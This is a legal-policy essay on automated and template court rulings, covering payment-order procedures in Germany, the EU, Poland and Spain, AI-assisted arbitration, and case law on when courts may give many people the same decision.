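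The order carries a court seal and a printed mark instead of a signature. It comes with a form for objecting and a notice that the court has not examined whether the company is entitled to the money. The customer has two weeks to object and doesn't need to give reasons. If the customer doesn't respond, the company can apply for an enforcement order, which the computer also produces. This second order has the effect of a default judgment, which a court gives against a party who fails to appear. The customer then has another two weeks to object. According to the European e-Justice Portal's *European payment order*, the EU's official guide to the procedure, a late objection to the first order is valid until the court issues the second, and after that it counts as an objection to the second.

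By the definition used here, both orders are fully automated decisions, and Germany has relied on them for over forty years. The procedure is the job of a court officer, the *Rechtspfleger*, and involves no judge's assessment of the merits, so the computer took over only the officer's check of a form.

German law also excludes some claims from the procedure. A creditor can't use it for consumer credit with an interest rate more than 12 percentage points above the base rate, for a payment that depends on something the creditor still has to do, or when the debtor's address is unknown and the court would have to serve the order by public notice. In all of these cases the debtor's silence would be poor evidence that the money is due, for example because a debtor the court can't find hasn't chosen to stay silent.

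### How much may the computer examine?

The EU has its own payment order for cross-border claims, and its rules require courts to look a little further into the merits. Article 8 of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 1896/2006* (2006) requires the court to examine whether the formal requirements are met and "whether the claim appears to be founded", but allows this examination to be automated. The creditor has to describe the evidence on the form but doesn't have to submit it. According to the regulation's recitals, a judge need not carry out the examination.

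Legal scholars disagree about what Article 8 lets a computer do, as Dymitruk (2025) describes in *AI-Based Automation of the European Small Claims Procedure*. Kościółek and Banaszewska argued in 2016 that the article calls for examining both the formalities and the merits, and permits automation without limiting it to either. Vytautas had argued in 2011 that a computer may only check that the creditor has filled in the form correctly, because it obviously can't judge whether evidence is sufficient or a claim valid. Dymitruk replies that the technology was different when Vytautas wrote.

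Dymitruk is right about the technology. A current language model could easily read a description of evidence and notice that an invoice for roof repairs doesn't support a claim for unpaid rent. But the creditor wrote the description, and neither a model nor a judge can tell from it whether the roof was repaired. Better software would catch more incoherent claims but hardly any more false ones, so debtors would still have to contest false claims themselves.

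Even a consumer who has received and understood a payment order may not contest it, because the contract provides for a penalty and they don't know that the penalty clause is unfair and therefore not binding. In the *Bondora* cases of December 2019, which concerned loans to Spanish consumers, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a court handling a European payment order may ask the creditor for the contract terms to check them for unfairness. A program that reads only the standard form can't make this check, because the form doesn't include those terms.

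The regulation otherwise relies on the debtor being able to object easily. The court must warn the debtor in the order that it relied solely on the creditor's information and did not verify it. The debtor receives an objection form with the order and has 30 days to return the form, without giving reasons. If the debtor objects, the case moves to ordinary civil proceedings unless the creditor has asked for it to end there.

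The regulation also bars the court from treating an order as delivered by legal fiction. If the court isn't certain of the debtor's address, it can't use methods of service that work without proof of receipt. But it can rely on an order left in the debtor's mailbox at a known address. The drafters considered this very likely to reach the debtor, though it doesn't prove that the debtor has read the order. In exceptional cases, such as an order based on false information, the debtor can ask for a review after the deadline.

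### What went wrong in Poland

Poland introduced electronic payment orders in 2009 and assigned them to a court in Lublin. Court officers formally issue the orders, so the system is not fully automated, but it handles simple money claims in bulk on the creditor's word. Many debtors didn't find out about the order against them in time.

Fraudsters soon exploited this system, according to *All Rise For the Honorable AI*, an article by AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin organisation that investigates automated systems. In it, Marcin Gorski, a law professor in Łódź who gives free legal advice, describes how dishonest businesses used illegally obtained personal data to claim debts from people and intercepted the orders, which defendants didn't have to receive in person. Pensioners on small fixed incomes were the easiest targets. Most victims sought help only several months into enforcement, when their money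 was already gone, and some were too ashamed to act even then. Gorski describes clients who could no longer pay for medicine and were close to suicide.

The fraud works even if the software has no flaw. The claimant states a false debt, and the court sends an order that never reaches the defendant. When the deadline passes without a reply, which normally suggests that the debt is real, the false debt becomes enforceable. A human clerk would probably have approved the same form.

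According to Gorski, the system should have detected warning signs, such as one company filing many similar claims or the same handwriting on all the documents. The handwriting is a good clue, but the number of similar claims is a poor one, since an honest phone company also files thousands of near-identical claims against its customers. A more telling sign would be that a company's defendants hardly ever sign for their post. A court can only see this by comparing files, which software does well and a clerk handling them one at a time does not.

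The Polish legislature mainly tightened the rules on identity and delivery. Since 2013, claimants have had to give the defendant's national identification or tax number, and the electronic procedure has been open only to debts that fell due in the previous three years. Until a 2019 reform of civil procedure, a court could treat the first letter in a case as delivered if the defendant failed to collect it from the post office. Now, if the defendant is a private individual and doesn't collect the letter, the claimant generally has to get a bailiff to deliver it or to establish where the person lives. This adds delay and expense to every such case, including the many in which the debt is real. It is unclear how much fraud the changes have prevented.

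### Spain's line between automated and assisted acts

Germany and Poland automated one procedure, while Spain's Royal Decree-law 6/2023 sets general rules for all its courts (BOE, 2023). Article 56 covers automated acts, which a suitably programmed system produces without human intervention in the individual case. Courts may automate procedural steps and simple decisions that require no legal interpretation. The article's examples include numbering pages, archiving cases, checking powers of representation and declaring a ruling final.

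Article 57 covers assisted acts, in which a drafting system produces a full or partial draft of a complex document. The system may produce a draft only when the user wants one, and the user must be free to change all of it. The draft has no legal force until a judge, prosecutor or senior court clerk, acting within their powers, validates the final text and takes responsibility for it.

The decree-law requires that courts can identify, trace and justify each automated act, perform the same act by hand, and reverse it afterwards. The criteria for decisions must be public and objective. Julià-Pijoan (2026), in *Una cartografía de las actuaciones procesales automatizadas*, considers these safeguards too weak and the boundary too vague. Julià-Pijoan reads Article 56 as covering only rule-based programs, which always give the same output for the same input, and not AI. An act is suitable for automation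 if the law states all the criteria and a programmer can turn each one into a parameter. The program should then reach the same result as a human official.

This test is sensible but harder to apply than it appears from the list in Article 56. For example, declaring a ruling final usually means counting days from the date of service. If the parties disagree about whether service was valid, someone has to interpret the law, and the program won't detect the dispute unless it has a field for it. A mistaken declaration can have serious consequences because a final ruling is enforceable.

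Spain's main test of automation is in payment orders. The justice ministry counted 177,000 applications in 2022 and estimates that they make up as much as 60 per cent of new civil cases (Ministerio de la Presidencia, Justicia y Relaciones con las Cortes, *Innovación en Justicia*, 2025). Under an earlier plan (Ministerio de Justicia, 2023), AI classifies the documents and extracts the data, and software robots then enter the data into Minerva, the courts' case management system. The robots follow fixed rules and imitate a clerk's clicks. By May 2025, cases were being registered and allocated automatically in the judicial district of Murcia. The robots had carried out 133,771 operations since January 2023, recently at about 525 a day, though an operation is a step in a file and not a decision.

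In *Hyper-automation of Order for Payment Procedures in Justice*, a legal analysis hosted by the Council of Europe, Kola, Gogu and Rroga of the University of Tirana's law faculty describe the project's software, which classifies applications, extracts data, registers cases, distributes them to courts and starts procedural steps. Lawyers have to file on a standard digital form so that the data are usable. People make the decisions that affect the parties' rights. The team finds the project compatible with the right to a fair trial, provided that it stays within these limits.

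The project may expand. The Ministerio de la Presidencia, Justicia y Relaciones con las Cortes' *Datos para mejorar la confianza ciudadana en la justicia* (2025), a set of slides from February 2025, lists three phases for the robots: registration and allocation, admission and correction of applications, and "decision and resolution". The slides don't explain what the robots would do in the third phase. They might only fill in and send a decision that a court clerk has already made. If they make the decision, the Tirana team's conclusion no longer applies to the project. Kola and colleagues warn of this kind of "functional expansion", in which systems built for simple tasks gradually take on more complex ones, and point out that even classifying an unusual document can involve interpretation.

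The ministry also plans AI assistants that draft decisions, one for payment orders and one for airline claims. Each assistant would analyse the documents, compare them with similar cases and suggest options. The judge would accept or reject these, and the assistant would then write a draft for the judge to revise. This fits Article 57. The project differs from the robots in Murcia, which handle cases where the defendant has not responded, because it can involve airlines that have filed a defence.

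### Contested claims: Estonia and private arbitration

Estonia's "robot judge", the best-known example of a machine deciding contested claims, never existed. In 2019 *Wired* reported that Estonia was designing one for disputes of up to €7,000, and other media repeated the story for years. The Estonian government later denied it. *Artificial Intelligence in Courts and Dispute Resolution* recounts that no project for a fully autonomous judge was under way, and that the government was only exploring digital tools to make the courts more efficient. The story was plausible because Estonia's courts are unusually digital and already handled payment orders electronically, but automating an uncontested payment order is a much smaller step than automating a dispute. As of 2026, there is still no public sign that an Estonian court lets software decide contested small claims.

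Private arbitration has come closer to letting AI decide cases. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association (AAA), a non-profit that administers arbitrations, launched an AI arbitrator for construction disputes decided on documents alone. Both sides must agree to use it. The AAA developed it with a unit of the consulting firm McKinsey, using the reasoning from more than 1,500 earlier construction cases. The system summarises each side's claims, lets the parties correct the summary, then assesses the evidence and drafts an award with reasons. A human arbitrator reviews every draft, can change it, and issues the award.

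The AI arbitrator is therefore a drafting system, despite its name. It weighs one side's account against the other's, which the payment-order computers avoid doing. The AAA has a person check each result, probably because an award is so hard to undo. A German debtor can stop a payment order by returning a form, but US courts set aside arbitral awards only on narrow grounds, which normally don't include factual errors. Letting the parties correct the summary is a good idea that courts could copy, since a party is more likely than a reviewer to notice that the system has missed an argument.

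Two Polish ventures give reason for caution about announcements in this field. In 2019, the founders of Ultima Ratio, an online arbitration court, expected to automate 80 per cent of case management and verdicts within a year. AlgorithmWatch found that five years later the system had never gone into operation, and the company was planning a new one, based on GPT models, that would cut the time for preparing decisions by 90 per cent. ENOIK, which opened in early 2024, uses software to suggest an outcome to the arbitrator based on more than half a million court cases, and promises a decision within 40 working hours. Anna Cybulko, a Polish expert on equality law, objects that people can't be held accountable for the result if a system forces them to work several times faster than normal. If she is right, the arbitrator's review is mainly a formality. Dymitruk uses the term "quasi-automation"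 for systems that formally only make suggestions but in practice decide.

### Does the argument from silence carry over?

The case for automated payment orders depends on the debtor staying silent, being able to object for free and without giving reasons, and actually receiving notice. The Polish frauds show how much damage a failure of notice alone can do. Not every country allows objections without reasons. Spanish law, for example, expects debtors to give them, which is harder for someone without a lawyer.

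In most of the template rulings discussed in the earlier sections, by contrast, the court rejects something the losing party has said. For example, a passenger has sued and the airline has filed a defence, a car buyer has appealed, or someone has objected to the same order for the fifth time.

| | Payment order | Ruling that rejects an objection |
|---|---|---|
| What the affected person has done so far | Nothing | Objected, usually with reasons |
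| What the court has to find out | Whether anyone disputes the claim | Whether the objection is right |
| How the person can stop the decision | Return a form within the deadline | Appeal, if the law allows it, usually with reasons and often with a fee |
| Who looks at the merits afterwards | A judge, for the first time | A higher court, which may limit its review |

The main argument for letting a computer issue payment orders is that a debtor's silence is evidence, though imperfect, that the debt is real. The same reasoning counts against letting the computer reject an objection, because an objection is evidence that there may be something to decide. A more accurate program doesn't change this. Its accuracy might support a different argument, that the software judges objections as well as a judge does, but nobody needed to show that for payment orders, and Germany's forty years of experience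 with them don't establish it.

Allowing defendants to object for free is also least effective at separating disputed claims from undisputed ones in repetitive mass cases. A passenger who is owed €400 can already apply for a German payment order, because the claim is for a fixed sum. But an airline that contests all such claims can return the objection form at almost no cost, and the passenger ends up in ordinary proceedings anyway. The procedure therefore works well against individuals who owe a phone bill but poorly against a company with a legal department. The difficult cases are those in which the airline files a defence; if it doesn't respond at all, the court can still rely on its silence and issue a default judgment using standard text.

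Payment-order law allows one kind of automated rejection. Under the EU regulation, a court can reject a creditor's application after an examination that may be automated, and the creditor cannot appeal. But the rejection does not decide the claim, so the creditor can apply again or bring an ordinary suit the next day. Automated rejection is tolerable here because the creditor loses only a little time and perhaps a fee.

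Some rejections of renewed objections could work the same way. If a court refuses a repeated request because it contains nothing new, and the person can file again with the missing document, a mistake may delay them by only a few weeks. This reasoning fails when something irreversible happens in those weeks. For example, a rejected asylum seeker whose follow-up application contained a new arrest warrant may be deported before they can file again.

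A court could also apply the payment order's conditions to rejections. The software would issue a provisional ruling, the person could object for free and without giving reasons, and a judge would then read the file from the beginning. German administrative courts can already decide simple cases in a similar way, without a hearing, and if a party requests a hearing in time, the decision is treated as if it had never been made. In those cases, however, a judge has read the file before the first decision.

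Such a system would save work only to the extent that people give up, and the number of mistakes that become final depends heavily on whether the people with good objections are the ones who persist. In an invented example, the software provisionally rejects 1,000 objections, 50 of them wrongly. If 600 people insist on a judge, the judge has 400 fewer files to read. If the wrongly rejected people insist at the same rate as everyone else, 20 of the 50 mistakes become final. If they are better at recognising a mistake and 80 per cent of them insist, 10 become final. If they are mostly people who struggle with official letters and only 40 per cent insist, 30 do.

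Silence may be weaker evidence of agreement here than in the case of a phone bill. A debtor who ignores a first order may agree that the money is due. Someone who objected, received a rejection under a court's seal and then stopped may also agree, but may have concluded that nobody was reading what they sent.

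## What separates a routine ruling from an individual judgment?

Long before software could write decisions, judges had to decide when an official may give many people the same answer. Most of their rulings concern government agencies, which dealt with applications in bulk early on. These rulings are still a useful guide for courts, since a judge owes the parties at least as much attention as a ministry owes a company applying for a grant.

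### A firm policy and something new to say

British Oxygen delivered gas in metal cylinders that cost about £20 each. From 1966, an Act of Parliament allowed the Board of Trade to give businesses grants towards new plant, normally 20 per cent of the cost. The company spent more than £4 million on cylinders in three years, so it stood to gain about £800,000. But the Board had a rule against paying for any item that cost less than £25. The company argued that an authority with discretion must decide each case individually and may not set itself a rule.

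The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, rejected this argument in *British Oxygen Co Ltd v Minister of Technology* (1970). Lord Reid started from a 1919 case in which Lord Justice Bankes had said that an authority may tell applicants its policy, hear them, and turn them down unless there is something exceptional in their case, but may not resolve to refuse to hear applications of that kind at all. Lord Reid agreed, but thought that a ministry facing a multitude of similar applications would almost certainly develop a policy precise enough to be called a rule. This was acceptable as long as the ministry would still listen to "anyone with something new to say". It didn't have to hold an oral hearing, and its officials had done enough by considering everything the company had put to them.

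Viscount Dilhorne agreed with the result but doubted whether Bankes's distinction suited a case like this one. It seemed pointless to him to make officials consider applications that were bound to fail under the policy, although people could still ask for the policy to be changed. Many judges with 300 flight cases to decide would probably sympathise. But someone has to read a letter to find out whether it merely repeats the usual request or challenges the rule. British Oxygen challenged the rule in its letters, arguing that a £25 limit made no sense for a company that bought cylinders in bulk. It received a hearing on that point, though it lost.

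Lord Reid's test covers what an authority must do once it has noticed something new, but it assumes that the authority will notice. That was reasonable in 1970, because a clerk had to open each letter. A drafting system may have no field for a new argument, so the argument could go unnoticed.

### Settling the general facts once

Carmen Campbell, a hotel maid with a back condition, applied for US disability benefits in 1979. She had to show that she could do neither her old job nor any other job that existed in significant numbers, given her age, education and experience. Until 1978, vocational experts usually testified at hearings about which jobs existed, and critics complained that the experts treated similar people differently. The government then replaced the testimony with a grid. An official determines the claimant's physical ability, age, education and work experience, then looks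 up whether enough suitable jobs exist for someone with that combination. The hearing judge found that Campbell was 52, had a limited education and an unskilled work history, and could do "light work". The grid showed that enough jobs existed for such a person, so the judge denied her benefits.

In *Heckler v. Campbell* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the Social Security disability grid. The law promised claimants an individual determination, but only some of the relevant facts differed from one claimant to another. Campbell could prove at a hearing how much she could lift, but the number of light jobs in the American economy was the same for everyone, so the government could settle it once in a public rule. More than a quarter of a million claims a year needed a hearing, and arguing about the job market at each one would have wasted time and brought back the inconsistency that the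 grid was meant to reduce. The Court also stressed that claimants could show that the grid didn't fit them, and that judges were not to apply its age brackets mechanically in borderline cases.

The difference between general and individual questions is probably the best justification for template rulings in court. A court can decide once for all flights whether a bird strike counts as extraordinary, but it has to decide case by case how long a bird strike delayed a flight. Courts can't make regulations, so they settle the general questions in lead cases, which are a weaker basis than regulations. The Supreme Court relied on the fact that rulemaking had given the benefits agency's general findings a fair test. A lead case tests general findings between only two parties, one of whom may have argued badly, and the answer is then applied to thousands of others. A court that relies on a lead case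 should therefore be more willing than the benefits agency to let a later party challenge it.

Justice Brennan's concurring opinion described how the personal half of Campbell's case went badly. "Light work" meant lifting up to 20 pounds. One doctor had written, without explanation, that she could return to "light-duty work", and another that she could lift only up to 10 pounds. If the judge had believed the second doctor, she would have counted as disabled under the same grid. Campbell, who had no lawyer, told the judge that she couldn't bend and that her doctor had warned her not to lift weights. The judge said "Uh-huh" and moved on. When she applied again, the agency found her disabled from January 1981, partly because of emotional complications that the judge had not explored at the first hearing. So the grid may have been sound and still produced a wrong result, because one input was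 doubtful and another was missing.

### When a list may say yes but not no

Seven years later, the Court struck down a different shortcut in the same benefits system. Officials compared adults' medical evidence with a list of 125 impairments they considered severe enough to presume disability. An adult who matched the list got benefits without further questions. If an adult didn't match, officials asked whether that particular person could work, and about a quarter of adult claimants qualified at this stage. Children, who made about 100,000 claims a year, had a longer list but no later stage, so a child who didn't match the list was denied benefits.

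U.S. law entitled a child to benefits for any impairment as severe as one that would disable an adult. The Supreme Court's *Sullivan v. Zebley* (1990) explains why the agency's list of qualifying conditions couldn't meet that standard. The list had no entries for Down's syndrome, muscular dystrophy or autism. A child who narrowly missed the cut-offs for both short stature and low IQ met neither entry, however severe the combined effect. Pain and the side effects of medicine didn't count. Some young people the agency had refused got benefits for the same condition when they turned 18. The government argued that a list was the only practicable method for children, because officials can't ask whether a child is able to work. The Court answered that officials could ask how the child walks, dresses, eats and plays, and that no fixed set of medical criteria could cover the variety of conditions.

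The adult list had most of the same gaps, but they did little harm because an adult who didn't match it still got an individual assessment. Matching a list of recognised cases is good evidence that a case belongs with them, but failing to match is much weaker evidence that it has no merit. A court could therefore grant claims that match a template and have a judge read the ones it would otherwise reject.

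Court cases usually have two sides, so automatically granting one party's claim also means automatically ruling against the other. A ruling that gives a passenger €400, for example, takes that money from an airline. Automating only the approvals is therefore most useful when the opponent is the state, which can decide to accept some wrong payments, or when the opponent has offered no substantive response.

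The government responded to the ruling by adding an individual assessment of how well each child functioned, as the Social Security Administration's *Supplemental Security Income; Determining Disability for a Child Under Age 18* records. In 1996 Congress replaced the standard the Court had relied on with a stricter one, according to the Social Security Administration's *Supplemental security income*. How much individual attention a case needs thus depends partly on how broad a question the legislature writes. Awarding a flat sum for any flight that is three hours late takes far less judgment than compensating each passenger for the inconvenience they suffered.

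### Two statutes on automated decisions

Germany and Finland each have a test in their general law on administrative decisions for whether a decision is routine enough to automate. Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2017, permits a fully automated decision only if a legal provision authorises it and the decision involves neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. An authority has discretion when it may choose between lawful outcomes. It has a margin of assessment when it applies a vague standard and the courts only partly review how it did so, as with the marking of an exam.

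Under section 53e of Finland's Administrative Procedure Act, an authority may automate a matter that needs no case-by-case consideration, or one in which a person has already dealt with the parts that do. At the Finnish patent and registration office (PRH), an officer can check and approve those parts in advance and leave the rest to the software. The chapter containing section 53e took effect on 1 May 2023, according to Finnish Customs.

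The two tests can give opposite answers. British Oxygen's grant was discretionary, so it would fail the German test, even though comparing a price with £25 requires no thought. The question of how much of a flight delay a storm caused has one correct answer in law, with no discretion or margin of assessment, so it would pass the German test if a statute authorised automation. It would fail the Finnish test, because someone has to weigh the airline's log against the passenger's evidence. The Finnish test suits courts better because much of a civil judge's work is deciding which account of the facts to believe, and that isn't discretion in the German sense.

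Section 24 of the same German Act partly makes up for this. An authority that automates decisions must consider any facts reported by a party that matter in the individual case and that the automated procedure wouldn't have found. This comes close to Lord Reid's condition, but it is a statutory duty.

The weakness of the Finnish test is that somebody has to decide which matters need no individual consideration, and that choice largely determines how a matter is handled. Finland therefore makes authorities decide openly and in advance. At Traficom, the transport and communications agency, the rules for processing a matter are fixed beforehand. The Legal Register Centre's *Automated decision-making* describes a separate decision for each type of matter, with the grounds for automating it. A person handles any file that doesn't meet the conditions, and anyone who receives a negative automated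 decision can ask for a review. Hirvonen (2023), a doctoral researcher in Helsinki, notes that the government's bill was limited to rule-based automation, which would exclude a language model that sorts files by what it has learned from examples. Finnish Customs doesn't automate sanctions, however simple, presumably because of their effect on the customer.

### Detention orders in bulk

On 14 December 2004, about forty members of the National Bolshevik Party pushed their way into the reception area of the Russian president's office in Moscow and called for his resignation. The police arrested everyone there, including a student named Valentina Dolgova, who said she had been swept along by the crowd. She spent almost twelve months in custody before a court convicted her and gave her a suspended sentence.

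By the summer of 2005, a Moscow court was extending the detention of all 39 defendants together. Their lawyers asked it to consider each person separately. In August the court noted this request, declared that it had considered everyone's health, family, age, job and character, and concluded that each of them might abscond. One defendant, Dolgova, had a permanent address, a place at university, no criminal record and a member of parliament who had vouched for her. The order didn't explain why any of this was insufficient.

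In *Dolgova v. Russia* (2006), the European Court of Human Rights found a violation of the right to trial within a reasonable time or release. It held that using one formula for 39 people was incompatible with this right "in itself", because it allowed the Russian court to detain a group without assessing each member. Dolgova did not have to prove that a proper assessment would have freed her.

A better sign of an individual judgment than personal detail is that a different fact could have changed the result. The August order listed nearly every personal factor that Russian law required but applied none of them to anybody. Generated orders could have the same flaw, even if they looked much more individual than the Moscow formula. A language model could easily write 39 different orders, each mentioning the right university and the right illness, but they would be no better if the court was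 going to order detention every time, whatever the file contained.

Judge Kovler, the only dissenter, accused the Strasbourg majority of much the same fault. He thought they had analysed their own case law exhaustively but had not applied it to Dolgova's detention, and that they had decided too quickly.

The European Court of Human Rights' guide to these rules, updated in February 2025, shows how later cases developed them. Courts may not give "abstract, general or stereotyped" reasons for detaining someone or prolong detention almost automatically. In *Dolgova*, suspicion alone was enough at the start of detention, but since a 2016 judgment the authorities have needed further reasons from the first prompt review by a judge. In 2025, the European Court objected to a mass arrest in Armenia in which the police had not assessed what each person had done.

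The court's treatment of time matters most for repeated objections. The danger that a suspect will flee necessarily shrinks during detention, and the danger of interference with the evidence normally shrinks as investigators take statements. The authorities must also show that the reasons for detention persist, and can't make the prisoner prove a reason for release. The lack of a new argument is therefore no reason to reject a repeated objection, unlike in *British Oxygen*, where the applicant had to offer something new.

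None of this bans standard text. A judge may adopt the specific points that a prosecutor has made. The European Court of Human Rights itself uses a formula for detention complaints. In *Case of Ovcharov and Others v. Russia* (2023), it dealt with 18 applications together, stated that it had found no "fact or argument" to justify a different conclusion from its earlier cases, and found a violation. A judgment on long pre-trial detention (European Court of Human Rights, 2024) has the same form. The court uses the formula to grant complaints on a point that earlier judgments have settled, and nobody stays in prison because of it, so the practice is not as hypocritical as it may look.

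### What copied reasons prove

The template in a Canadian case came from one of the parties. Eric Cojocaru suffered brain damage at birth. After a 30-day trial, the judge held a hospital, a nurse and three doctors liable and awarded $4 million, according to York University's *Supreme Court of Canada condones copying in Cojocaru* (2013). The judge had copied 321 of the judgment's 368 paragraphs from the family's written submissions without saying so. The Court of Appeal ordered a new trial because it wasn't satisfied that the judge had thought about the case independently.

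In *Cojocaru v. British Columbia Women's Hospital and Health Center* (2013), the Supreme Court of Canada unanimously disagreed. The law presumes that judges act with integrity. To overturn a judgment for copying, a party must show that a reasonable person would conclude that the judge "did not put his or her mind to" the facts, arguments and issues, according to the test quoted by Mondaq. Relevant factors include how complex the case is, how much the judge copied, and what role the copied parts play in the reasons. The trial judge had rejected some of the family's main arguments, which showed independent thought.

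The Supreme Court then examined the merits, upheld the judgment against one doctor and dismissed the claims against the other four defendants. The trial judge had considered the case well enough for the process to be fair but had still got most of the liability wrong. The test for copying therefore does not measure whether a ruling is correct.

For template rulings, *Cojocaru* suggests looking at what the judge changed. If a judge corrects six drafts out of eighty, that is some evidence that the judge read them. If all eighty go out unchanged, nobody can tell from the rulings alone whether the drafts were good or the judge never looked. The presumption of integrity could still protect the judge who signed them, but it can't protect a fully automated ruling because no judge has considered the file.

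### Five questions

These cases and statutes come from different countries and areas of law, and none of them offers a complete test. Together they suggest five questions about any file that seems to fit a template.

1. Is the law settled? If a higher court may be about to change it, as happened with the diesel appeals in Stuttgart, a court that uses the template is copying a guess.
2. Are the decisive facts few and undisputed? Facts about the world can come from a lead case, but facts about the person have to come from the file.
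3. Does the decision involve discretion? A firm policy can make a discretion predictable, as the £25 limit did, but someone must still be able to depart from it.
4. Is there anything new? Lord Reid asked whether the applicant had said something new. The detention cases show that something new may also have happened without anyone mentioning it.
5. How grave would a mistake be, and could anyone reverse it?

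The more serious the consequences of a mistake, the more certain a court has to be about its answers on the other criteria before it relies on a template. A simple case doesn't become complicated just because a lot depends on it.

### Four filings

The table applies the questions to four invented filings.

| | Thousandth identical objection to a parking fine | The same, with a medical emergency | Fourth identical objection to detention | Asylum appeal in standard wording |
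|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law settled? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Often, for each country of origin |
| Facts few and undisputed? | Yes | No | No | No |
| Discretion? | A little | A little | Yes, such as bail | Usually none |
| Anything new? | Not in the letter | Yes | Yes, time has passed | Can't tell from the appeal |
| Grave or irreversible? | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Suitable ruling | Template | A judge reads the file | Individual judgment each time | Individual judgment, with shared findings on the country |

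Suppose a city reserves a street for residents with a new sign, and drivers object that the sign is confusing. A court has found the sign clear enough in a lead case. When the thousandth driver sends the same letter from the same website, the court has nothing left to decide, and the city can refund the fine if the template turns out to be wrong. A strict reading of the German test would still exclude this case, because German law allows a court to drop proceedings over a minor offence if it considers a penalty unnecessary. Under the more sensible approach in *British Oxygen*, the court can have a policy of not dropping such cases, provided that it considers good reasons for an exception.

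If a thousand drivers object that they misread the same sign, a judge who takes the files one by one may never notice the pattern. Software that groups the files can count these objections. The count doesn't prove that the sign is confusing, because a website that offers free objection letters can also produce a thousand of them. But it is a reason for a judge to look at the sign again before the court sends out another thousand rejections.

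In the second filing, a driver uses the same letter but adds a sentence at the end. A passenger was having a severe allergic reaction, so the driver stopped at the nearest space and went with her into a clinic. The sign no longer matters. A judge has to decide whether there was a real emergency and whether it explains how long the car stayed there. An admission record from ten minutes before the ticket would help the driver a lot, while a ticket issued five hours after admission would raise questions. The software can leave these questions to the judge and only has to detect that the last sentence isn't in the other 999 letters.

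If drivers learn that mentioning an emergency sends their case to a judge, more of them will mention one. A court could reasonably ask for a date, a place and some document before treating the claim as new. It shouldn't let the software decide whether the claim is true, because then no judge would assess the claim of a driver who had a real emergency.

The third filing comes from a prisoner awaiting trial, who has sent the same page after two, four, six and eight months, changing only the date. A program that compares texts would correctly detect nothing new in the objection, but the prisoner's circumstances have changed. After two months the police were still looking for witnesses, and after eight they have interviewed them all. If the likely sentence is a year, the prisoner has already served two thirds of it without a conviction and has much less reason to flee than at the start. The court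 has to examine these changes even if the prisoner mentions none of them. If it wrongly rules against the prisoner, the lost months can be compensated with money but not restored.

Software could still help here, for example by listing how long the prisoner has been in custody, what the investigators have done since the last review, and whether a legal time limit is near. A convicted prisoner's repeated claim that a witness lied at the trial is different, because the passage of time alone does not change it. A court could therefore give a fourth identical letter a short standard answer, after checking that no new evidence came with it.

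In the fourth filing, a lawyer has used the same ten pages for every client from one country. The standard wording reflects how the lawyer works and contains very little about the client, whose reasons for fleeing may be in the record of the asylum interview. Germany's test of discretion would not help here, because the authority must grant refugee status to any applicant who meets the legal conditions. The difficulty is in establishing the facts, above all in deciding whether to believe the applicant.

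*Heckler v. Campbell* shows how a court could divide the work. The security situation in a region is the same for all applicants from there, so judges can examine it thoroughly once and reuse the text until the situation changes. But they need to judge individually what would happen to each applicant. Identical wording in the rulings would then be acceptable. In *M.A. v. Cyprus* (2013), a Kurdish asylum seeker from Syria complained to the European Court of Human Rights about a group of deportation orders in identical terms. The court found no collective expulsion, because the authorities had examined each person's asylum claim individually and the standard wording didn't prove otherwise. But the applicant had been put in the wrong group, and his deportation order was a mistake because his asylum case was still open.

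### Is sorting already a judgment?

A sceptic could accept all five questions but object that somebody has to answer them for every file. To be sure a letter contains nothing important, the reader has to know what might be important, which is a large part of what judges know. The court therefore saves little time if a judge does the sorting, and if software does it, the software is in effect judging cases.

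In *Artificial Intelligence in Judicial Decision-Making*, Dolidze (2026) distinguishes automation, which takes over technical tasks such as registering cases and sorting documents, from decision support, which affects the substance of legal reasoning. Sorting can be either. Sending family cases to the family judge is a technical task. But when software puts Campbell in the "light work" row, or an appeal in the group for dismissal, it has largely decided the case, so the sceptic is right about this kind of sorting.

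Some sorting takes much less judgment. Without understanding a letter, a program can check whether it is word for word the same as 999 others. It can also check a file against criteria that judges have chosen, such as flight distance or date of purchase. Choosing the criteria takes judgment, as it did for OLGA, but others can examine those choices. A program can't look for an unexpected argument in free text this way, because nobody can write a criterion for something they haven't thought of.

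German tax law avoids part of this problem by letting taxpayers flag what needs human review. Tax offices can process returns automatically, but each return has a field for information the taxpayer thinks a human should consider, and an official looks at whatever is entered there. Courts could easily copy this, but it depends on people knowing which of their facts matter. Campbell, who had no lawyer and limited English, might have left the field empty.

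Language models change the argument somewhat, because they can read free text and would probably detect the allergic reaction in the second parking case, though they could miss such details in other cases. But a court that uses one to sort cases can't claim that the sorting is only clerical. It should treat the sorting as part of the ruling, by recording why each file went into its group and letting the person argue that it doesn't belong there, as Campbell was allowed to argue about the grid.

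It also helps to ask the software whether a file is clearly the same as the others in its group, rather than whether it contains an exception. This question is easier because the software can send every doubtful file to a judge instead of having to recognise anything that might matter. How much doubt is too much depends on the stakes. Suppose a judge takes 10 minutes to read a file, and the court considers wrongly rejecting a good parking objection as bad as wasting 10 hours (600 minutes) of the judge's time. The judge should then read any file with more than a 1 in 60 chance of containing a decisive exception. If wrongly keeping someone in prison is as bad as wasting 1,000 hours, the threshold falls to 1 in 6,000. The chance that two more months have changed the case for detention is far higher than that, so the judge should read every objection to continued detention.

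The sceptic's objection is therefore strongest in the cases where courts shouldn't be sorting by machine anyway. It still applies to low-value cases, because sorting mistakes tend to repeat. If the criteria for parking fines leave out a good defence, the court will make the same €30 mistake for every driver who had that defence, until someone reads one of their letters.

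## Does the law allow a machine to issue a court ruling?

A court needs legal authority to let software issue rulings, even if it can sort its cases perfectly. Most of the rules compared below let software prepare a ruling that a judge then adopts. None clearly allows software alone to decide a dispute in which both sides have made their case, and several forbid it. The reasons for these limits differ, which affects how much a legislature could change.

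### Can software be a tribunal?

Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights guarantees a fair hearing by an "independent and impartial tribunal established by law" to anyone whose civil rights or criminal liability is at stake. This covers flight claims, diesel appeals and even traffic fines. It doesn't cover asylum cases, because the European Court of Human Rights held in *Maaouia v. France* (2000) that decisions on the entry, stay and deportation of foreigners concern neither civil rights nor criminal charges. In the EU, Article 47 of the Charter of Fundamental Rights gives asylum seekers a similar guarantee.

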